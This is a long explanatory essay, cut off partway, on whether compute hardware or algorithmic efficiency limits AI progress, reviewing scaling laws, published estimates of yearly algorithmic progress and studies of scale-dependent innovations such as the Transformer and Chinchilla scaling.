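# Algorithms or hardware: which constrains progress in advanced AI?

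## What would it mean for hardware or algorithms to be the binding constraint?

Artificial intelligence systems improve mainly because developers use more computing hardware to build them and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same hardware. Both have been happening quickly for more than a decade, so it is hard to tell which of the two holds progress back. The answer matters for US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, which work only if a chip shortage slows a country's AI industry by more than clever engineering can make up. Predictions about what happens once AI systems do AI research also depend on the answer, since developers can change software in weeks but need years to build a chip factory.

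Much of the argument is at cross purposes, because people mean different things by "compute", by "algorithms" and above all by a limit.

### Compute and what it buys

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building or running a system. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. They also use "compute" loosely to mean the chips that do the calculation. These chips are often counted in equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's AI computing power equals that of about 20 million H100s.

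Training compute is used to make one model, and figures for it usually cover only the final run. Experiment compute is used for the trial runs that show a developer which ideas work. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes, people who say "compute" most often mean training compute and sometimes mean experiment compute, so two people can agree that "compute is the bottleneck" while thinking of different shortages.

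In pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) predicted that better post-training would raise what a given pre-trained model can do but would not let it skip whole generations of scaling. That was before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026 lists a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests, so the 2024 prediction calls for some caution.

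What extra compute buys is surprisingly regular. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources behind it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which in slightly simplified lettering reads:

loss = e + a/N^m + b/D^n

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants, and e is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in N cuts the middle term by the same fraction, and likewise for D and the last term, so equal improvements require ever larger amounts of hardware. Training compute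 is about 6 × N × D, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, takes a hundred times the compute.

Better methods improve these terms of trade. If a new technique reaches the old loss with half the compute, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 2: under the old method, a developer would have needed twice the compute to match it. For post-training techniques, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) sets out a way to estimate the number. Find a smaller model with the technique that beats a larger one without it, preferably of the same design, and the ratio of their training compute gives a lower bound. Multiply a developer's training compute by the gain over some reference method and the product is its effective compute. (*Efficiency vs Capability* uses that phrase for something else, the research work that a stock of chips can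 supply, so it pays to check which is meant.)

"Algorithmic progress" usually means the rise in this gain over time, but most measurements also count better training data. The gain may also change with the size of the training run. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one, fits the definition badly. It can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing capability, but Epoch AI points out that it does not let a developer go beyond what its largest earlier models could teach.

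Progress also depends on data, electricity, money and researchers. Data can run short, and if D is fixed in the formula above, the last term stays the same however large the model grows. Data centres need electricity, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists power among the things that may slow the growth of compute. Money pays for all of this, but at the largest scale its effect is delayed because it funds construction projects that take several years, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes. Researchers supply ideas and judgement, and they could become the scarce input if AI systems learn to do only part of their job.

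### Two senses of "binding"

In the strict sense, an input is the binding constraint when adding more of any other input doesn't increase output. A workshop with ten bicycle frames and forty wheels can make only ten bicycles, however many wheels it adds, so frames are the binding constraint. People who say that AI "needs chips, full stop" have something like this in mind.

Economists more often use "binding constraint" in a marginal sense. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed that a poor country's government decide which problems to tackle first by ranking them according to how much a small relaxation of each would directly help. A constraint that scores zero is not binding at all. The most conspicuous distortion can rank low on that test. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if it has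 nothing worth investing in. Similarly, the input to AI that has grown the most, or that costs the most, need not be the one where a small increase would help most.

Compute and research labour are measured in different units, so it helps to compare their effects in percentages. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the others held fixed. In the marginal sense, compute is the tighter constraint if adding 1% more compute raises progress more than adding 1% more research labour does. This comparison ignores price, and 1% more chips may cost a laboratory far more than 1% more staff. A developer that divides its budget well will keep shifting money between the two until the last dollar spent on each buys the same progress, at which point the binding constraint is its total budget.

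The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another, connects the two senses. At zero, the inputs behave like frames and wheels. At 1 or above, enough of one input can always make up for the other staying fixed. Between 0 and 1, a constraint starts out marginal and ends up strict as the other input grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity is 0.5 and that research output equals 2 / (1/compute + 1/labour), with both inputs starting at 1. Doubling the labour raises output by a third. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, and a million times the labour leaves it just short of 2, because compute is still 1. A laboratory at the start of that path would be right to say that it needs more researchers, but further along, extra researchers would add almost nothing without more chips.

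Nobody knows how well compute and labour substitute for each other in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate this and found that they substitute well in one version of the model, but hardly at all in a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

### Three questions that debate runs together

The question of what constrains AI progress can be about what limits the best model anyone can build now, what limits how fast the frontier (the level of the most capable models) moves, or what limits a follower trying to reach a level somebody else has already reached. Evidence about one of these is often used to answer another. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek was catching up when it came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. Its success is little evidence of whether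 it could have got there first, though it was natural to conclude from it that chips mattered less than people had thought.

Hardware and algorithms constrain today's best model equally under the definition of effective compute, which is the product of hardware and algorithmic efficiency. A 1% increase in either raises effective compute by 1%. They differ in how quickly they can change. A developer can use a proven technique in its next training run, while a new data centre takes years. But a developer with enough money can at least order a data centre, which it cannot do with a technique that no one has thought of yet.

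How fast the frontier advances depends on how fast hardware and algorithmic efficiency grow. Hardware grows with investment and manufacturing capacity. Efficiency grows with research, and most of the disagreement among specialists is about what that research requires, including whether it needs a great deal of hardware.

Followers have an easier task, since they can copy published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones, or distil a leader's model. They also gain by waiting. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021 because computing became cheaper and algorithms improved. They call this the access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance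 over time. The same improvements also have a performance effect, because whoever has the biggest budget can now buy more performance than before. If everyone gets the improvements at the same time, followers reach the leader's previous level but the leader stays ahead. The lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits.

Measurements of how quickly developers catch up with earlier models can also overstate progress in the best algorithms. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that its very fast estimate depended on models such as Grok 3, whose developer was widely believed to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next developer to match such a model may need far less compute. That saving is real, but part of it reflects the first developer's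 inefficiency, and the most efficient methods in the field may have improved much less.

### An illustration with round numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 each year. Because the two factors multiply, the usual way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Compute then accounts for 56% of the growth (log 4 / log 12) and algorithms for 44% (log 3 / log 12).

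Real estimates have the same form. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023 physical compute grew about a millionfold, while better pre-training algorithms contributed a further factor of around 22,000. On a log scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. The researchers warn that nobody directly observed a 22,000-fold saving, and that the effects of new methods and larger scale are hard to separate because the two tended to arrive together.

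Such shares measure how much each factor grew. They don't show what would have happened to one factor if the other had stopped growing, so compute's larger share doesn't establish that compute is the constraint. Two imaginary worlds could both produce the 4x and 3x figures. In one, efficiency gains come from researchers thinking, and the research uses no chips. In the other, they come entirely from experiments, so efficiency grows only as experiment compute grows, and experiment compute rises in step with training compute.

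| Yearly growth of compute | Effective compute if research needs only people | Effective compute if research needs only experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12x | 12x |
| 2x | 6x | settles at about 3.5x |
| none | 3x | starts at 3x, sinks towards no growth |

The historical record would contain only the top row, which is identical in both worlds, as are the 56% and 44% figures. But if compute were frozen, progress would continue at a decent pace in one world and eventually stall in the other.

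Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the mathematics of the right-hand column. Write G for efficiency and X for experiment compute. Their assumption is that

dG/dt ∝ G^(1−β) × X^λ

where a β above zero means that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing by G shows that efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if X^λ rises as fast as G^β. The growth rate of efficiency therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. (With the round numbers above, λ/β is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.79.) Halve the growth rate of all research and training compute, and the growth of capability halves too. Their yardstick for capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time.

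They then added human researchers as a second input, with estimates for OpenAI, and the loss came to about 45% instead of 50%. Most of that 45% comes through training runs rather than experiments, because on their figures a given percentage of extra compute does roughly three times as much through larger training runs as through research. The result therefore supports the experiments-only world less than its size suggests. They also didn't test the assumption that research needs chips. Their empirical check used 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families to examine how capability responds to training compute, and its result would be the same however research worked.

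Besides limiting experiments, a freeze on compute could slow efficiency gains in another way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If so, part of the measured 3x gain in efficiency came from the 4x growth in compute.

Compute growth also depends on algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. If algorithms had not improved, AI products would have been worse, investors would presumably have put up less money, and compute would not have grown fourfold a year. A log share can therefore understate the contribution of either input, and we can't tell which from the 56–44 split.

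## How fast do better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs?

Researchers usually give the rate of algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, a capability that takes 9 units of training compute today will take 3 units in a year and 1 unit in two years. Some papers give a halving time instead, which at 3x a year is about seven and a half months. Published estimates run from under 3x to about 60x a year. Compounded over three years, 3x becomes 27x and 60x becomes 216,000x. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, notes that a rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute needs a lower threshold as methods improve.

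Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing the first model to reach some capability with later models that matched it using less compute. The estimates mostly don't show whether the same savings would have improved the best model at the time.

### Lines through the cheapest models

The more intuitive of the two standard methods starts from a fixed capability, such as 40 points on an index that averages several benchmarks (standard tests). The researcher lists every model that has reached 40 points and keeps only those that needed less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots the remaining models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The line slopes downward, and its steepness is the rate of progress.

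Estimating this rate requires only a release date, a training compute figure and a benchmark score for each model, but the last two are hard to get. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long because models soon get nearly everything right.

Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which covers models from 2023 to 2025. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks to estimate the rate at which the required training compute fell for each of a dozen capability levels. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average with weights that Scher chose by judgement was about 60x. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher, and by Scher's calculation took about an eleventh of the training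 compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 46x a year.

Each line has only a few points, often from a short period. At one of Scher's capability levels, the slope implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. The first model on that line was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Similarly, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that over twelve months gives an even more absurd reduction of 5^12, or about 240 million times a year. In both cases, the method counts a difference between two companies as a change over time.

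Errors in the compute figures especially distort the result because the method picks the model that used the least compute at each step, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year until he corrected a couple of such mistakes.

### Statistical models of compute and date

The alternative is to choose a formula that predicts a model's capability from its compute and release date, then find the constants that best fit all known models. This method can use many more models, but its estimate will be wrong if the formula is wrong. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, applied it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It kept the scaling law for model size and data, but assumed that efficiency grows exponentially with the release date. It measured capability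 by how well a model predicts text, and estimated that efficiency grew about 3x a year for pre-training alone.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to use benchmarks instead, so they first had to put models that had taken different tests on one scale. They gathered 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

score = S(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a says how sharply scores rise with capability, and S is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since the sets of tests overlap, the fit can rank two models that never took the same one. The next step relates capability to training compute F:

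C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from families of models that a developer had built with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. They then calculated every other model's b from its capability and compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise with compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

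The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. By the same rough calculation, they would still have gained about 0.3 a year if training compute had stayed fixed. That holds only if better methods help equally at every scale, an assumption Cunningham and colleagues flag as a weakness of existing estimates.

The estimate depends on k, which comes from only twelve models, four each from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. A low k means that extra compute improves models little, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, the rate at the capability frontier fell to 2.7x, while a plain regression on compute and date gave 20x. As in the 2024 study, compute and methods had improved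 together.

### The estimates side by side

Anson Ho, who led both of these studies, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that his best guess was 10x a year, counting post-training. He said the number might change from one day to the next. Whitfill and colleagues had estimated about 3.5x from the growth of time horizons.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
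| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | Time horizons | 3.5x | 2x–37x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 6x | 1x–50x (95%, across model families) |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress*, December 2025 | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x; Scher's own view is 20x | 2x–200x (80%, around 20x) |
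| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | Judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability*, October 2026 | Mainly inference compute | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

The 3x figure describes a period that ended before reasoning models appeared, and its interval has since widened. The original paper estimated that the compute needed halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 1.8x to 6.3x a year. A recalculation on updated data raised the upper end to 64x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6x a year and cites a 2024 study, so it seems to rely on the older interval. *The Closing Window*, published six months later, gives 3x to 60x.

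The newest estimate in the table is also the lowest, but that isn't evidence of a slowdown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is about how efficiently a finished model can do research work, so its average gives half the weight to a study of inference prices. That study found the cost of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2x a year for openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. (Raw prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.) The other half of the weight goes to older estimates for training, one of which is close to zero because it leaves out every gain that grows with scale.

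### Objections to the estimates

The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this could badly bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to compute and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress, whereas the estimate is too high if those developers are the least efficient. By Whitfill's estimate, progress could be as much as nine times slower than the study found, and Ho concedes that this may be a devastating rebuttal.

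*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. According to a commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed. A comparison based on dates alone would suggest that efficiency fell tenfold in those two years.

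Estimating k within one developer's family, as Ho and colleagues did in 2025, removes part of the problem, though b still comes from comparing different companies' models. Ho defends "several times a year" by pointing out that different methods all allow for fast progress. That agreement counts for less because Ho led three of the six estimates in the table, and Scher's compute figures also came from Epoch AI. A comparison between OpenAI's own models is more persuasive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's other models, the improvement amounts to 2x–5x a year. Differences between companies can't explain that result, although distillation from a larger model could.

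A critic thought that inefficient models had inflated Scher's estimate, so Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim that those models drove the result. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but nobody outside OpenAI has a good figure for it. Starting that trend line with o1 instead of Grok 3 would make the slope gentler. Scher's and the critic's forecasts were not very far apart. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic, working from Scher's data, predicted about 13-fold.

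Developers also train with particular benchmarks in mind. If they do more of this each year, measured progress will overstate real progress. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers publish scores with benchmarks on which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, but random splits of the benchmarks would give a gap that large about one time in five. Even if the gap is real, at k = 0.168 it equals only a doubling of compute, and a one-off doubling can't explain a 6x gain every year. However, the comparison used just 19 benchmarks, and training for a type of task can also raise scores on benchmarks whose results the developer doesn't publish.

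Missing data on post-training can make the estimated rate too low or too high. The 2024 study left out post-training, so it missed any gains from it. Studies based on benchmarks include those gains but usually omit the compute used to achieve them, which makes recent models appear to have needed less compute than they did. Scher thinks the missing compute was less than a tenth of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models he studied, with exceptions such as Grok 4. There is no reliable rate for post-training alone. Anthropic has informally estimated it at 3x a year, without giving its reasoning.

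Reasoning models also shift compute from training to use. To complete Artificial Analysis's tests, the newer Qwen model generated about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Running the newer model therefore takes more compute, which offsets part of the elevenfold saving in training.

### How much of it is better data?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient over that period, and Ho doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain that. One possible explanation, from the researcher Beren Millidge, is that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Early language models learned from barely cleaned web text. Developers now filter that text, adjust the mix, and add synthetic data written by other models, often for particular tasks. Ho puts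 OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model, but only once a larger "teacher" model exists. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. This is usually counted as a 33-fold gain in efficiency, which leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A developer starting from nothing would have needed 103% of BERT's compute to produce DistilBERT.

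Data may also explain some of the differences between developers. Byrnes suspects that Gopher did so well for its compute because DeepMind could train it on about 20 times as much text from books as the later models had.

However, these estimates don't fully support the idea that distillation and better data explain most of the progress. Ho and colleagues estimated 6x a year when they excluded models they knew to be distilled, and 5x when they included them. Some distilled models probably remained in the first estimate, because companies don't always disclose distillation, but one would expect a bigger change if distillation were behind most of the measured progress. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, and Byrnes points out that better training data helps only slightly with predicting a fixed body of text. If that's right, data could account for much of the difference between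 the study's 3x a year and the higher rates from benchmarks, but for little of the 3x itself.

### What the published rates measure

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, noticed that three well-known figures are close. The 2024 study implies roughly 3x a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x. The study of inference prices found about 3x. Byrnes argues that the figures agree by accident, because they describe different things.

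Byrnes sorts the improvements by kind. He estimates that changes to the learning algorithm itself have produced less than a 10x efficiency gain in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. This leaves out the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He doesn't know how to quantify the inventions that made it practical for models to handle long texts. Tuning software to particular chips can save a lot of compute at first, but the savings are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. He puts better data in its own category, and in another he puts changes such as reasoning and the ability to handle images, which he thinks efficiency figures describe badly.

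On this account, the 2024 study's 3x figure mostly reflects the Transformer and the 2022 correction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that both help more in larger training runs, so scaling up alone can look like better algorithms. Byrnes accepts the figure for inference and attributes most of it to distillation. A commenter objected that distillation should give a one-time gain, but Byrnes replied that small models keep improving because the large models they learn from keep improving.

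Byrnes is more puzzled by Amodei's 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000x over seven years. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and see the share of their capacity in use drop from 60% to 40% because they now spend longer exchanging data. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. The company may count this as 1.5x of algorithmic progress, but an outsider sees only that it has more compute. Some readers replied that Amodei was guessing the current rate and may not have meant it to cover all seven years. Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when easier improvements were still available.

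His low figure for the learning algorithm is also open to challenge. One commenter listed 15 improvements that the experiments behind it had never tested, and estimated that one of them, a training technique called Muon, gives a gain of about 2x by itself. Another argued that reasoning training does count as efficiency, because a small model with it can match a much larger one without it. That follows from the definition of compute-equivalent gain, but the definition gives no sensible number for tasks that the old methods couldn't have done with any amount of compute.

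As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. He guesses that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 5x from the learning algorithm, 2.5x from tuning and 8x from data. Without the hardware, the improvement is 100x, or about 1.9x a year, which is slower than every central estimate in the table. But GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, so gains that grow with scale would barely show in this comparison.

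The compute needed for a given capability therefore probably falls several-fold each year, at least for models much larger than GPT-2. The exact rate is uncertain. Swapping one Llama family for another changes the estimate fivefold, and most published intervals run from about 2x to well beyond 30x. The rates from benchmarks are more useful for predicting how soon followers will reach today's best models, because followers also benefit from distillation and better data. Those rates are probably too high for progress at the frontier.

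## Do better algorithms help more when there is more compute?

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress applies at every scale only if better methods save the same fraction of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Some methods do, but others, which researchers call scale-dependent innovations, save a larger fraction in larger runs. If most past gains came from scale-dependent methods, some of the progress included in the yearly rates came from growth in compute rather than from research alone. Developers with small budgets would also have gained much less from the same ideas than developers at the frontier.

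### How a gain can grow with scale

Reducible loss is the part of a model's error that more compute could still remove, which is the total loss minus e in the scaling law. Suppose it equals A × C^(−a) when a developer spends compute C with the old method, and B × C^(−b) with the new one. If a and b are equal, the two methods form parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the new one saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If b is larger, the new method's line is steeper and the fraction it saves grows with compute.

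The compute-equivalent gain depends on how much compute, C′, the new method needs to match what the old one achieves with C:

B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives

gain = C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1−a/b)

If a/b = 0.75, the gain grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times more compute multiplies it by 10. A method that saved half the compute in the small run would save 95% in the large one. The constant in front of C^0.25 can also be so small that the new method does worse than the old one in small runs.

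Here C is the old method's compute. If the new method's compute grows 10,000-fold instead, the exponent becomes b/a − 1, which is one third in this example, and the gain grows about 22-fold. This second version is usually the right one for historical comparisons, which start from a modern model's compute and estimate how much more the old method would have needed.

### Small runs explain little of the progress

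The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated the total efficiency gain from pre-training algorithms at about 22,000x. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out where that gain came from. They ran ablations on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

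The largest gain from any single component was 1.87x, from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's calculation instead of after it. Adam, now the usual rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, gave 1.67x over a simpler predecessor. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x, and changing the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made little difference.

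The gains also overlapped. The full move from an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer, improved efficiency 7.9x, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7x. Reversing four of the changes made since 2017 reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33 instead of the predicted 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so swapping parts one at a time overstates each part's contribution. The size of the overlap depends on how the gains are estimated, though. Curves fitted across many model sizes give the 7.9x and 1.33x figures, while individual training runs give 5.9x and 2.7x.

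Estimates from other studies put the gains at about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives about 76x, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### Training LSTMs and Transformers at different sizes

An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer relates the tokens in a passage directly to one another. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

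At a reducible loss of 3.4 (the 5.3 in the comparison above minus an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9), the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a reducible loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. The fitted scaling exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. At those rates, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with LSTMs and about 1,700 times as much with Transformers. Reversing the four post-2017 changes lowered the Transformer's exponent only to 0.089, so those changes barely affected how well it scales.

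### Splitting a budget between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent change that the team identified was a new rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, a rule now named after DeepMind's model Chinchilla. Later work traced the error in the 2020 recommendation to experiments on small models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a warm-up phase at the start of training that had the same length in every run.

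*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the 2022 scaling law as true and works out what following the 2020 advice would cost. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, its formulas give these results:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.43 |

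Training by the Chinchilla rule could have reached 0.53 with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so switching to it gives a gain of 3.7x. By the same formulas, the two rules do about equally well at 10^19 FLOP, and the gain reaches about 7x at 10^23. The gain keeps growing because the Kaplan rule trains larger and larger models on too little text. Whether developers lost this much is unclear, since nobody knows how many followed Kaplan's 2020 advice.

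### How solid is the total?

Extrapolated to the same 2023 budget, the move from LSTMs to Transformers trained by the Kaplan rule gives 352x. The Chinchilla rule adds 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. That is 2.1x a year since 2012, and it falls short of the 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. (Some commentaries quote more than 20,000x, which comes from an earlier version of the paper and from larger budgets.)

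In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. It is even longer for the LSTMs, whose largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer with the 2023 budget. Over that range, a small error in the slope greatly changes the result. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger and kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

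The slope also depends on how well the team trained its LSTMs. The team used a single layer, following good practice from 2017, and found that two layers did worse. But it found very little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning to scale Transformers, and it acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute, in models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The older LSTM is still the right baseline for explaining progress since 2012, but the 352x doesn't show that Transformers are the only design that scales well.

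The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech modelling, but several studies of other architectures and training methods found little difference in the rate of improvement. Nobody appears to have repeated the LSTM comparison with larger language models.

The closest study to a larger replication tests only Transformers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest data was 12 times as efficient as the oldest. The 3.7x gain is consistent with the MIT team's finding that changes to the Transformer after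 2017 add up to little, and it comes from runs with about a hundred times as much compute. The 12x gain from data would more than account for the remaining gap of 6.5x, although it covers a later period and is based on benchmark scores instead of loss. These gains also overlapped. Changing the recipe and the data together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44x.

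Patel and Han caution that a small experiment may not reveal a new method's purpose. Very large training runs tend to break down, for example because the adjustments to the parameters suddenly become enormous or the chips run out of memory. Many changes to the Transformer prevent such failures, so they may make a large run possible even if they save almost no compute in a small one.

### Which improvements depend on scale?

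Six months before the MIT paper, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing innovations into two groups in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. A compute-independent innovation gives similar gains in small and large runs. A compute-dependent innovation helps a lot in a large run, but in a small one it does little or even makes the model worse.

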